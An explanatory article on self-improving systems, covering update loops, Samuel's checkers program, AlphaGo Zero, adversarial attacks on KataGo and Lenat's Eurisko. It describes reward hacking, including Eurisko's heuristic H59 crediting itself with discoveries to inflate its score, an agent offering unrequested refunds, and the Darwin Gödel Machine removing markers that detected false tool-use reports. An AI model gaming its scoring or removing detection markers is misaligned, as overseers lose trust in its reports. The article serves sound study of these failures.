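# Autonomous systems that learn from experience and upgrade themselves

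## How a system can improve itself without being told how

A self-improving system is a computer system that records what happened when it acted and uses that record to change itself so it can do better on later attempts. The idea is nearly as old as programmable computers. An example from the 1950s is a checkers program that adjusted the numbers it used to judge a position. In the 2020s, most self-improving systems are software that runs on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language and code. Such software can write notes for its own later use, build tools, edit its own code or retrain the underlying model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as moving from research prototypes into deployment.

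The designers of such a system decide what counts as success and how the system should change after a success or a failure, and they build the version that makes the first attempt. The system improves "without explicit instructions" only in the sense that they don't tell it how to succeed. For example, someone who doesn't know any strong openings can still write a game-playing program that gets one point for a win.

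An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. Its objective is that goal expressed as a score, such as the number of games won or tests passed. A method is a way of pursuing the objective, devised by either a person or the system. Experience is the record of the system's actions and the feedback that followed. The update rule is the procedure that turns experience into a lasting change in the system. In the cases relevant here, people write the objective and the update rule, and the system finds the method.

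### The update loop

One line of notation covers nearly all of these systems. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a study of self-improvement that goes wrong, write it as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ (theta) stands for all the parts of the agent that can change. τ (tau) is the record of one task: the starting situation, the action the agent took, the situation that followed, and so on to the end. r is the feedback on that task, and f is the update rule. f takes θ, τ and r and returns θ′, the updated parts the agent starts its next task with, and the cycle repeats. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) divides the same cycle into four components: the inputs, the agent system, the environment it acts in, and an "optimiser", which corresponds to f.

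The agent's own behaviour produces τ, so an agent that never tries a method gets no evidence about it. An early change in behaviour also alters the evidence behind every later change. Two copies of an agent with the same f can therefore end up working quite differently if they start with different tasks.

The feedback can come from the agent itself. Shao and colleagues allow r to be the agent's critique of its own work, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also allows it to be just the agent's confidence in its answer. The formula treats all feedback the same way, even though an agent's marks for its own essays are much less objective than the result of a board game.

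For the designer, the problem is to choose f. Gao and colleagues state it as a maximisation over a sequence of tasks:

max over f of Σ U(Πⱼ, Tⱼ)

Πⱼ is the whole agent system as it stands when it reaches task j, Tⱼ is that task, and U, the utility, is a single number for how well the system did. U may combine the feedback with other measures, such as completion time or robustness. The formula has no built-in push towards harm, but anything else people care about, including avoiding harm, counts only if someone writes it into U.

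### What can change, and for how long

In a simple learner θ may be two or three numbers. In a language-model agent it can be almost anything. Ren and colleagues divide such an agent into the weights, which are the numbers inside the trained model that determine its output, and the scaffold, which is everything around the model that makes an agent of it (many engineers say "harness"). Within those two, these are the parts that existing systems change:

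- The weights themselves, through further training on examples or scores that the agent's own work has produced.
- Memory, meaning stored text or data from earlier tasks, which the scaffold retrieves and shows to the model in later ones.
- Tools, the programs an agent can call on, such as a search function or a file converter. Some agents write a tool during one task and keep it for the next; others fetch tools from public code repositories.
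- Workflow, the order of the steps and the division of labour, for instance whether a second model checks the first one's answer. A system called AFlow represents the workflow as code and searches for versions that score better.
- The scaffold's code, which in some systems includes the code that carries out the changes.

Surveys divide agents into parts in different ways. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* counts prompts (the standing instructions the model receives with every task) and the messages agents send one another as separate parts. However the parts are divided, an agent is self-evolving if its own experience changes any of them, and so its later behaviour.

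Engineers often keep a model's weights fixed and change the parts around it, known as the scaffold. An agent with a frozen model like this can still change a great deal. Gao and colleagues compare 24 representative systems and mark only two as changing the policy held in the model's weights, but thirteen as changing their prompts. Cost is probably a large part of the reason. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slow, expensive and global in their effects, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse.

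A change also has to last beyond the task. As an agent works, it accumulates half-finished plans, intermediate results and a record of the conversation, which Ren and colleagues call an execution state. This state can strongly affect the agent's behaviour, but the agent typically discards it when the task ends. Suppose a user asks an assistant for shorter answers and gets them for the rest of the conversation. If the answers are long again in the next conversation, the assistant followed an instruction without changing θ. If the assistant instead saved a note, "this user wants short answers", and the scaffold loads it in later conversations, then θ has changed, although the model's weights are the same.

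Gao and colleagues include persistence in their definition and add two conditions. The change must come from the agent's own experience, and the agent must be able to start its own learning, by exploring or by reflecting on its results. That excludes a model that a company retrains every few months on data its engineers have picked, however much the model improves. They apply the definition loosely, though, because few systems fully met it in 2025. They describe self-evolution without human intervention as an aspiration, not yet the norm, and place existing systems on a scale leading up to it.

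### A delivery robot with two routes

The loop is easier to follow with numbers in it. Imagine a robot that carries parcels from a depot to an office block. Two routes connect them, a street and a footpath behind a care home. The engineers give each trip a score r, the number of minutes saved against an allowance of 20, so a 12-minute trip scores 8. For each route the robot keeps one number, Q, a running average of what that route has scored. After a trip it corrects the number for the route it took:

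Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the error, the gap between the latest score and the estimate. α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. With α at 0.5, the estimate moves halfway towards the latest score. Both estimates start at 0. The robot takes the route with the higher estimate, except on occasional trial trips (here the second and fifth), when it takes the other one. Without these trials, it would keep taking whichever route it took first, because any positive estimate is higher than the untested route's 0.

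| Trip | Route | Reason | Minutes | r | Q, street | Q, footpath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | street | coin toss | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | footpath | trial | 8 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | footpath | higher Q | 16 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | footpath | higher Q | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 5 | street | trial | 12 | 8 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 6 | footpath | higher Q | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9.25 |

On trip 3 something held the robot up for eight minutes, and the footpath's estimate fell from 6 to 5. That was still above the street's 4, so the robot kept using the footpath. After trip 6 the footpath's estimate is 9.25 and the street's is 6, so the robot will take the footpath on every trip except the trials. Nobody chose the footpath, and no line of the program favours either route. The engineers may well have expected the street to win.

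(The street scored 8 both times, yet its estimate stands at 6. With α at 0.5 the starting value of 0 still carries a quarter of the weight after two updates. Early guesses fade, but they take a while to do it.)

In the notation of the loop, θ is the pair of estimates, which has gone from (0, 0) to (6, 9.25). τ is the route taken, r is the minutes saved, and f is the one-line formula. The formula, α and the schedule of trials never change. Ren and colleagues would therefore call the robot a learning system, because they reserve the term "full self-improvement" for systems that rewrite their own logic or their own way of learning. The looser usage counts any lasting change that comes from experience, which has the advantage of putting a checkers program and an agent that edits its own code on one scale.

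Suppose a fallen tree now makes the footpath trip take 19 minutes. Then r is 1, the footpath's estimate drops to 5.125, and the system takes the street on the next ordinary trip. It switches without anyone having to learn about the tree or edit the program. If α had been 0.1 from that point on, the system would have needed five slow trips in a row to switch, but a single unlucky trip would also have changed the estimate much less. The engineers have to choose α, and the right value depends on how often the world changes, which they may not know.

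The footpath is narrow, and on every trip three of the care home's residents, some with walking frames, have to step onto the grass to let the robot pass. Because r counts only minutes, this doesn't change any figure in the table. The robot still looks like a success by those figures, and it keeps using the path.

If the engineers had taken off two points for each resident, trip 2 would have scored 6 instead of 12. The footpath's estimate would have risen only to 3, and on trip 3 the robot would have returned to the street, whose estimate was 4. The update rule works correctly in both versions. Under the original score, a better learner with more trials would only have found the footpath sooner. The robot's choice changes because of the penalty, which had to come from a person who knew about the residents.

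### Specifying a goal or specifying a method

The engineers could have avoided the trouble by writing "always take the street". Someone can inspect a prescribed method like this in advance, walk the street, and know what the robot will do. But the method fails when roadworks block the street. If the engineers prescribe a goal instead, the robot can adapt to roadworks, a new bridge, and conditions that nobody thought to list. However, it can also use any method that scores well, including methods the engineers would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

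A reviewer can read a method to see how a system will behave, but reading a goal and an update rule is not enough, even if both are short and free of errors, because the behaviour also depends on experience the system has not had yet. A reviewer who approved the delivery robot before its first trip, for example, would have seen two zeros, which did not show how it would behave after learning from its trips.

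Most real designs mix the two. The engineers could ban the footpath and let the robot learn among the remaining routes. The ban prescribes a small part of the method and, like other such rules, covers only what somebody thought of. A riskier mixture puts advice about method into the score. A programmer might give a chess program points for capturing pieces as well as for winning, because good players usually capture pieces. The program may then learn to capture pieces and lose the game, because the update rule treats the extra points as part of the goal, though the programmer meant them as a hint.

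Companies faced this trade-off long before language models. IBM's October 2001 manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, argued that computer systems were growing too complicated for people to manage; some operating environments had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. It named its remedy after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. A business owner would set the policy, and the machines would work out the details. One of IBM's sample instructions was to watch competitors and, in any market where they were winning, adjust prices and the supply chain to match.

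The IBM researchers Kephart and Chess developed the idea in more detail in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). They wrote that policies would "specify what is desired, not how it is to be accomplished". A database with hundreds of settings that few people knew how to adjust would tune itself by experimenting with them. Each component would have a software manager that ran the update loop by monitoring the component, analysing the results, planning a change and carrying it out.

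Kephart and Chess expected such systems to reduce human error in day-to-day operation but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in the goals. They also expected bad policies to be hard to trace, because a policy affects the machine's configuration only indirectly. An administrator who sets a wrong value by hand can at least inspect it. They noted that even "maximize utility" requires someone to write a complicated function of many attributes. The pricing instruction has a further problem if the competitor's machines are also learning. Each side then adapts to the other's changing behavior, and Kephart and Chess warned that nothing guaranteed such a process would settle.

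They wanted people to have better ways to state goals, and they wanted systems to behave reasonably even when the goals were wrong. To keep behavior reasonable, they proposed extra checks on incoming goals and, where those failed, "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior". This is sensible, but it leaves open who supplies the notions and in what form, so the original difficulty remains.

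### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on an objective without doing what its designers meant it to measure. The robot on the footpath is a borderline case because it does deliver parcels quickly, which is what the score measures, and the harm comes from something the score leaves out.

Suppose the software logs a delivery as soon as the robot's satellite position comes within 30 metres of the office, and the robot can vary where it turns round. On one trial trip, it turns back at the edge of that circle. The trip is short and still counts as a delivery, so it scores highly, and the robot raises its estimate of the score for turning back early. After a few more trips, the robot is regularly driving to the edge of the circle and back, earning a high average score without delivering the parcel.

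The robot can do this without intending fraud or having any notion of what a delivery is. The update rule raises the estimate of whatever came before a high score, as the early turn did. An engineer who checked every line of that rule would find no bug, because the mistake is in the 30-metre figure.

Language-model agents can do the same thing through memory alone, with a frozen model. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that learns from past cases and the feedback on them. Because refunds tend to go with positive feedback, the agent starts to offer them to customers who have not asked for one. Shao and colleagues use the term deployment-time reward hacking for cases where an agent in use relies on a shortcut from its memory that has gone along with past success, even where the shortcut works against the user's needs or the interests of the business. A manager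 who watched only the customers' feedback would think the agent was improving, because the cost of the refunds would show up in the accounts, which are not part of r.

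## Game programs that taught themselves: Samuel's checkers player and AlphaGo Zero

The delivery robot's score left out the people on the footpath. Board games avoid this problem because the rules define who wins, and nothing off the board counts. Game programs can therefore test whether an exact objective is enough to make a self-taught system reliable.

Arthur Samuel of IBM built an early self-taught checkers program in his spare time. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than its programmer.

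Samuel wrote in his 1959 paper that programming computers to learn from experience should "eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort", though his own program still needed a lot of it. This remark about saving labour is the closest the paper comes to the broader definition of machine learning often credited to him, as the field that gives computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". That sentence is not in the paper, and a biographical page, *Arthur Lee Samuel*, calls it a universally cited paraphrase.

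### How the checkers program learned

The program chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves and at most 20, counting each side's turn as one. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, on the assumption that it would always pick the highest score and its opponent the lowest. The score was a weighted sum, or polynomial:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

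Each x measured a feature of the position, such as how many squares a side could move to, and each w set how much that feature counted.

Samuel tried two ways of learning. In rote learning, the program saved the positions it met in play, along with the score it had calculated for each by looking ahead. If it later looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, it got the benefit of a six-move search while searching only three moves. It then stored the new score for use in later games.

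Storage was scarce, so the program deleted positions it had not used for a while. By the time of the paper it held about 53,000. It played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a real improvement in the middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions.

Generalization learning changed the weights in the sum instead. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha's weights changed after every move, while Beta's stayed fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to push it toward a different strategy when it was stuck.

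Alpha couldn't wait for the end of the game to find out whether its weights were any good. So at each turn it saved the score that the sum gave to the position, and at its next turn it looked ahead and compared the new score with the saved one. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier position had been better than its score, and that the features in its favour deserved more weight. Alpha was learning to match, at a glance, what it would find by searching. For each feature it kept a running correlation C:

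C ← C + (s − C)/N

Here s is +1 if the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta and −1 if it had the opposite sign. This is the delivery robot's formula with 1/N in place of α. N rose in steps from 16 to 256, so each move had less effect as evidence built up. Features with a strong correlation got large weights. The sum used 16 of 38 features at a time, and the program replaced those that repeatedly had the weakest correlation.

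### The piece-advantage term

Samuel did not let the program change the weight of one other feature, the difference in pieces between the two sides. If the sign of this weight were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. Samuel therefore treated the sign as one of the instructions that define the task.

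A footnote gives another reason, and I find no clearer early account of how a learning rule can go astray.

The update rule adjusts the program to make a position's current score match its score a few moves later, but the scores can match without helping the program win. A program could match them perfectly by counting the squares on the board, since that number never changes. Samuel noticed this opportunity for reward hacking and removed it by hand with the fixed piece term. Because the piece count changes during a game, the other features have to help predict it.

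The fix had a drawback, because a checkers player wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move, not by having more pieces. The program tested for a win separately, but it could rarely search far enough ahead to find one, so for most of the game it learned from the piece count as a substitute for winning.

### What went wrong in training

Alpha's first 28 games were erratic. At least 20 features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign, so the program had counted each of those two as good at one time and bad at another.

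Samuel traced much of this to the evidence the program learned from. When an opponent blundered, delta rose, and Alpha credited the rise to its own features. New features jumped to the top after a few moves. The program credited a spectacular capture to the position just before it rather than to the quiet moves that had made it possible. A lucky win could also give Beta a bad set of weights.

In response, he made corrections smaller when delta was positive, replaced features more slowly, assigned credit over a longer span of moves, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had switched off the copying during part of the second.

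People who played the program after the first series called it a better-than-average player. But it could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, an ending the rote learner could have looked up. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), reported a much better way of scoring positions, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

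### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, competing for territory and capturing stones by surrounding them. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from records of expert human games and then improved by playing against themselves. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing against itself, a method called self-play.

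AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, with weights θ, that takes in a position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations using Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that have turned out well so far, moves that the network rates highly and moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the program uses that value to update its averages for the moves that led there. The share of simulations that went through each move from the current position gives a second set of probabilities, π. Moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than those chosen using p, because π draws on 1,600 simulations instead of a single network evaluation.

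The search therefore supplies the training targets. When a game ends, the program knows the result z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts θ to reduce this quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the error in predicting the winner. The second part, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. If the network gave a move 20% and the search gave it 60%, training pushes the network towards 60%. The third part discourages very large weights. A better network then makes the next search stronger, which gives better training targets.

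Samuel's Alpha also learned to match its own search, but it needed the piece term to tie its scores to the game. In AlphaGo Zero, the scores are tied to the game by z, the actual result. AlphaGo Zero also kept a version of Samuel's contest between Alpha and Beta. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it as the source of training games only if it won more than 55%.

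In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

"Without human knowledge" is a slight overstatement. The programmers supplied no strategy, but they did supply the rules, a scoring method, a network whose layout matched the board, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original.

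### The openings it found and dropped

Go players have developed standard corner sequences, or *joseki*, over centuries. AlphaGo Zero came across several of them in its own games, and Silver and colleagues tracked how often each one appeared. After 10 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence began with a weak move. At 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, a sequence professionals also play, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. The program later switched to a previously unknown variation.

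AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in an odd order. Human beginners learn about the ladder, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only much later in its training.

The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict human players' moves. It predicted 54% of professional moves correctly, compared with 49% for AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

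Samuel would probably have disagreed that the new openings were the machine's own idea. He wrote that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In a sense that is true of AlphaGo Zero, since its openings follow from the rules of Go, the update rule and some random numbers. But nobody could have predicted its openings or its weaknesses from these.

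### Beating KataGo

KataGo is a public Go program that learns by self-play in much the same way and plays far above the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond, but could not see the network's weights.

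The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. These wins relied on a technicality, although KataGo had trained under the same rules. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

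So they trained another adversary against the patched version, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move, which is enough for it to play far better than any human. At ten million visits per move, which take over an hour, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

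The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack by studying its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others have since beaten several more leading Go programs the same way.

This failure came from a gap in KataGo's experience. In self-play a program meets only opponents that play as it does, and they seldom build such rings, so it gets almost no feedback on them. This isn't reward hacking, because the designers wanted KataGo to win at Go and its score measured that correctly. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training fell well short of that, but its results against ordinary opponents didn't reveal this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far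 as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

### How the defences held up

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games at 32 visits against a network from May 2023. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

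In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. In the first defence, attacker and defender took turns training over nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a network design that can directly relate distant parts of the board. KataGo's usual design works up from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this caused the weakness.

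| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| More practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
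| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows come from different attackers, so they don't show how one attack fares as search increases. The attacker that won 81% against the arms-race defender at 512 visits, for example, won only 4% at 4,096. All but one of the attacks in the table are variants of the ring. The exception, the 91% attack, gets KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

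The defences made attacks require more computation, and each one worked against the attack it had trained on. But KataGo failed to generalise to rings with a slightly different arrangement of stones inside, which a human would see as the same trick. Since the vision transformer was also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they don't rule out that another network design would fix the problem.

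Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer some support for a different design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network alternates the two kinds of layer, and on 24 recorded games of the original attack it cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But they didn't train a new attacker against it, which is the test the other defences failed. Their 19-by-19 Go networks had also learned from human games, so the result neither strengthens nor weakens the suspicion about self-play.

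### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The researcher who learned the ring attack worked out a machine's method by studying its games. Doing the same for a program that plays well all round is harder, because it is strong in many kinds of position. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, taught itself chess as well as Go. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity, although it was never trained on human games.

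Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. They looked for candidate concepts, each a simple direction in the network's internal activity with consistently higher values along the chosen line.

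To test each candidate concept, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

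Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles built on the surviving concepts. They tried one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

All four improved. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

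In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The weakness let AlphaZero give up its queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

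This evidence is encouraging but thin. Four grandmasters solved about a dozen puzzles each per phase, and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced are less prone to that. The researchers also struggled to describe what the puzzles for a given concept had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned a method that nobody can yet put into words.

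The study also treats AlphaZero's chosen line as correct throughout. That is reasonable for teaching chess, but it makes the technique poorly suited to finding blind spots like KataGo's, because a concept extracted from a position the program misjudges would contain the same mistake.

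## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules

AlphaGo Zero adjusted the weights of its network using a fixed rule that its programmers had written. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began at Stanford University in 1976, could also edit the rules that guided its learning. Lenat called these rules heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. His paper *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) describes them as "compiled hindsight".

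### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of Lenat's doctoral project, AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics. It altered and combined the concepts, tried the results on examples, and kept those that its heuristics rated as interesting. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases, which led AM from the divisors of a number to the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on an interview with Lenat, reports that AM's progress stalled after about 200 discoveries. The share of worthwhile new concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and AM started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

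Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which AM was now applying to numbers. He decided to let the program discover new heuristics the way it had discovered mathematics, by applying its existing heuristics to heuristics. *EURISKO* (1983), the main paper on the program, describes the early results as terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part. Many of these parts were over a page of code long, and a small change to that much code usually breaks it. Over six years Lenat split these parts into dozens of short, labelled pieces. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce useful rules.

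### How one rule edited another

Eurisko stored each thing it knew about as a unit, a record with named slots. A unit could describe a number, a weapon or a heuristic. Each unit had a Worth, a score from 0 to 1,000 that the program changed as results came in. The energy gun, a weapon in a war game, started at 500 and dropped to 100 after simulated battles in which ships added enough armour to stop it.

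Eurisko kept an agenda for each topic, such as games, that ranked tasks and listed the reasons for doing each. The program picked a topic and rechecked the reasons for its top task. If they were out of date, it moved the task down the list and tried the next one. It then ran the heuristics that might help with the task and recorded how well they worked. Some heuristics added new tasks to the agenda. Other things being equal, the program preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, so a rule's score affected how much influence it had later.

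Heuristics were units too, so they could be the subject of a task. In one case Lenat describes, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and a second heuristic was to generalise anything with such a record. Using a third, Eurisko found that H12's test for possible relevance joined several conditions with AND, and made a copy, H12′, that joined them with OR. H12′ passed the test far more often but was useful no more often than H12. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of the new rules were bound to be too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded how well each one worked. Two of them, one in altered form, became permanent.

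A heuristic could also edit itself. In a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), Lenat describes a rule, R26, that used a lot of computing time. Applied to itself, R26 produced a version that ran only when there was time to spare. The new version's Worth rose as the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

In the notation of the update loop, part of the update rule f was now inside θ, the parts that can change. Lenat had hoped to go further and stored the program's main control loop as a unit that it could edit, but those edits always caused bugs. Eurisko did somewhat better with small pieces of its code. It found that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are the same, could often replace a slower test called EQUAL, and it made the swap in its own code. Most swaps of this kind were useless or harmful, but a few made the program faster.

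### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known results came from Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest in the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters, including armour, engines and weapons, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. The fleets then fought each other, and their designs largely decided the battles.

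Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game, along with a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko made random changes, simulated a battle between two fleets, and listed the differences between the winner and the loser. It turned those differences into candidate design rules and checked them against earlier battles. If several candidates remained, it built fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. The rules that survived then guided the next round of changes. According to Johnson, Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles.

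The fleet that Eurisko entered in July 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly all its rivals had about 20 ships with huge guns, which the game's designers had calculated was the best possible kind of fleet. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five. After the fourth exchange, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

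One of the strangest ships came from an accident in a simulated battle, when a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side and the enemy could not hit it. Eurisko turned this into a design rule and later produced a ship whose only use was to destroy such boats. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, it could leave its unhittable boat in front, withdraw and repair the other ships, and start the battle again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

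Many of Eurisko's finds were loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people on board to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat also describes fighters that carried their own launching equipment and then threw it away, which saved the cost of a carrier.

The term "reward hacking" fits the fleet's win rather well from the organisers' side, since they had meant the rules to reward believable naval design. For Lenat it was not reward hacking, because his aim was to win under the published rules and the fleet did.

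The rules changed for 1982. Players could no longer repair damaged ships, for example, which made the unhittable boat nearly worthless. Many of Eurisko's specific rules became useless, but a more general rule, to choose values that are almost but not quite extreme, still applied. The new fleet was mostly fast ships with no armour, and it also won. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before the event, which would not have been enough time to find a winning design in the first year.

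Lenat had a large part in both wins. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He put the credit at about 60% for himself and 40% for Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He reports no run without his selections that would test this estimate. The closest comparison comes from another of Eurisko's subjects, a simulation of evolving animals, where random mutation made almost no progress but mutation guided by the program's heuristics made rapid progress. That suggests the heuristics helped, at least in a simpler problem.

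### A heuristic that raised its own score

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but when he read the rule he could not see what was so good about it. He watched it run and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat does not give the formula for calculating Worth from discoveries, but a heuristic clearly gained Worth if it was recorded as the source of valuable ideas. Heuristics could write to that record, so H59 could reach the highest Worth without discovering anything. Eurisko generated many variant rules, and its scoring favoured those credited with good discoveries.

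H59 changed the record from which the program calculated its score, which makes it an early case of a system interfering with its own scoring. The delivery robot that turned back at the edge of the 30-metre circle was different, because its trips really happened and the engineers had measured them badly. A better test of which conjectures were valuable would not have stopped this, because H59 would have attached its name to the better conjectures instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, did something comparable in 2025, when it removed markers that researchers used to detect false reports of tool use.

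Lenat found this kind of failure particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

The idea is sound, but it depends on what the protected part contains. If Lenat had locked only the code that calculated Worth and left the list of discoverers open, H59 could have carried on as before. The paper does not list what the meta-level contained or report any attempt to get around it. The protection also prevents the program from improving the locked code.

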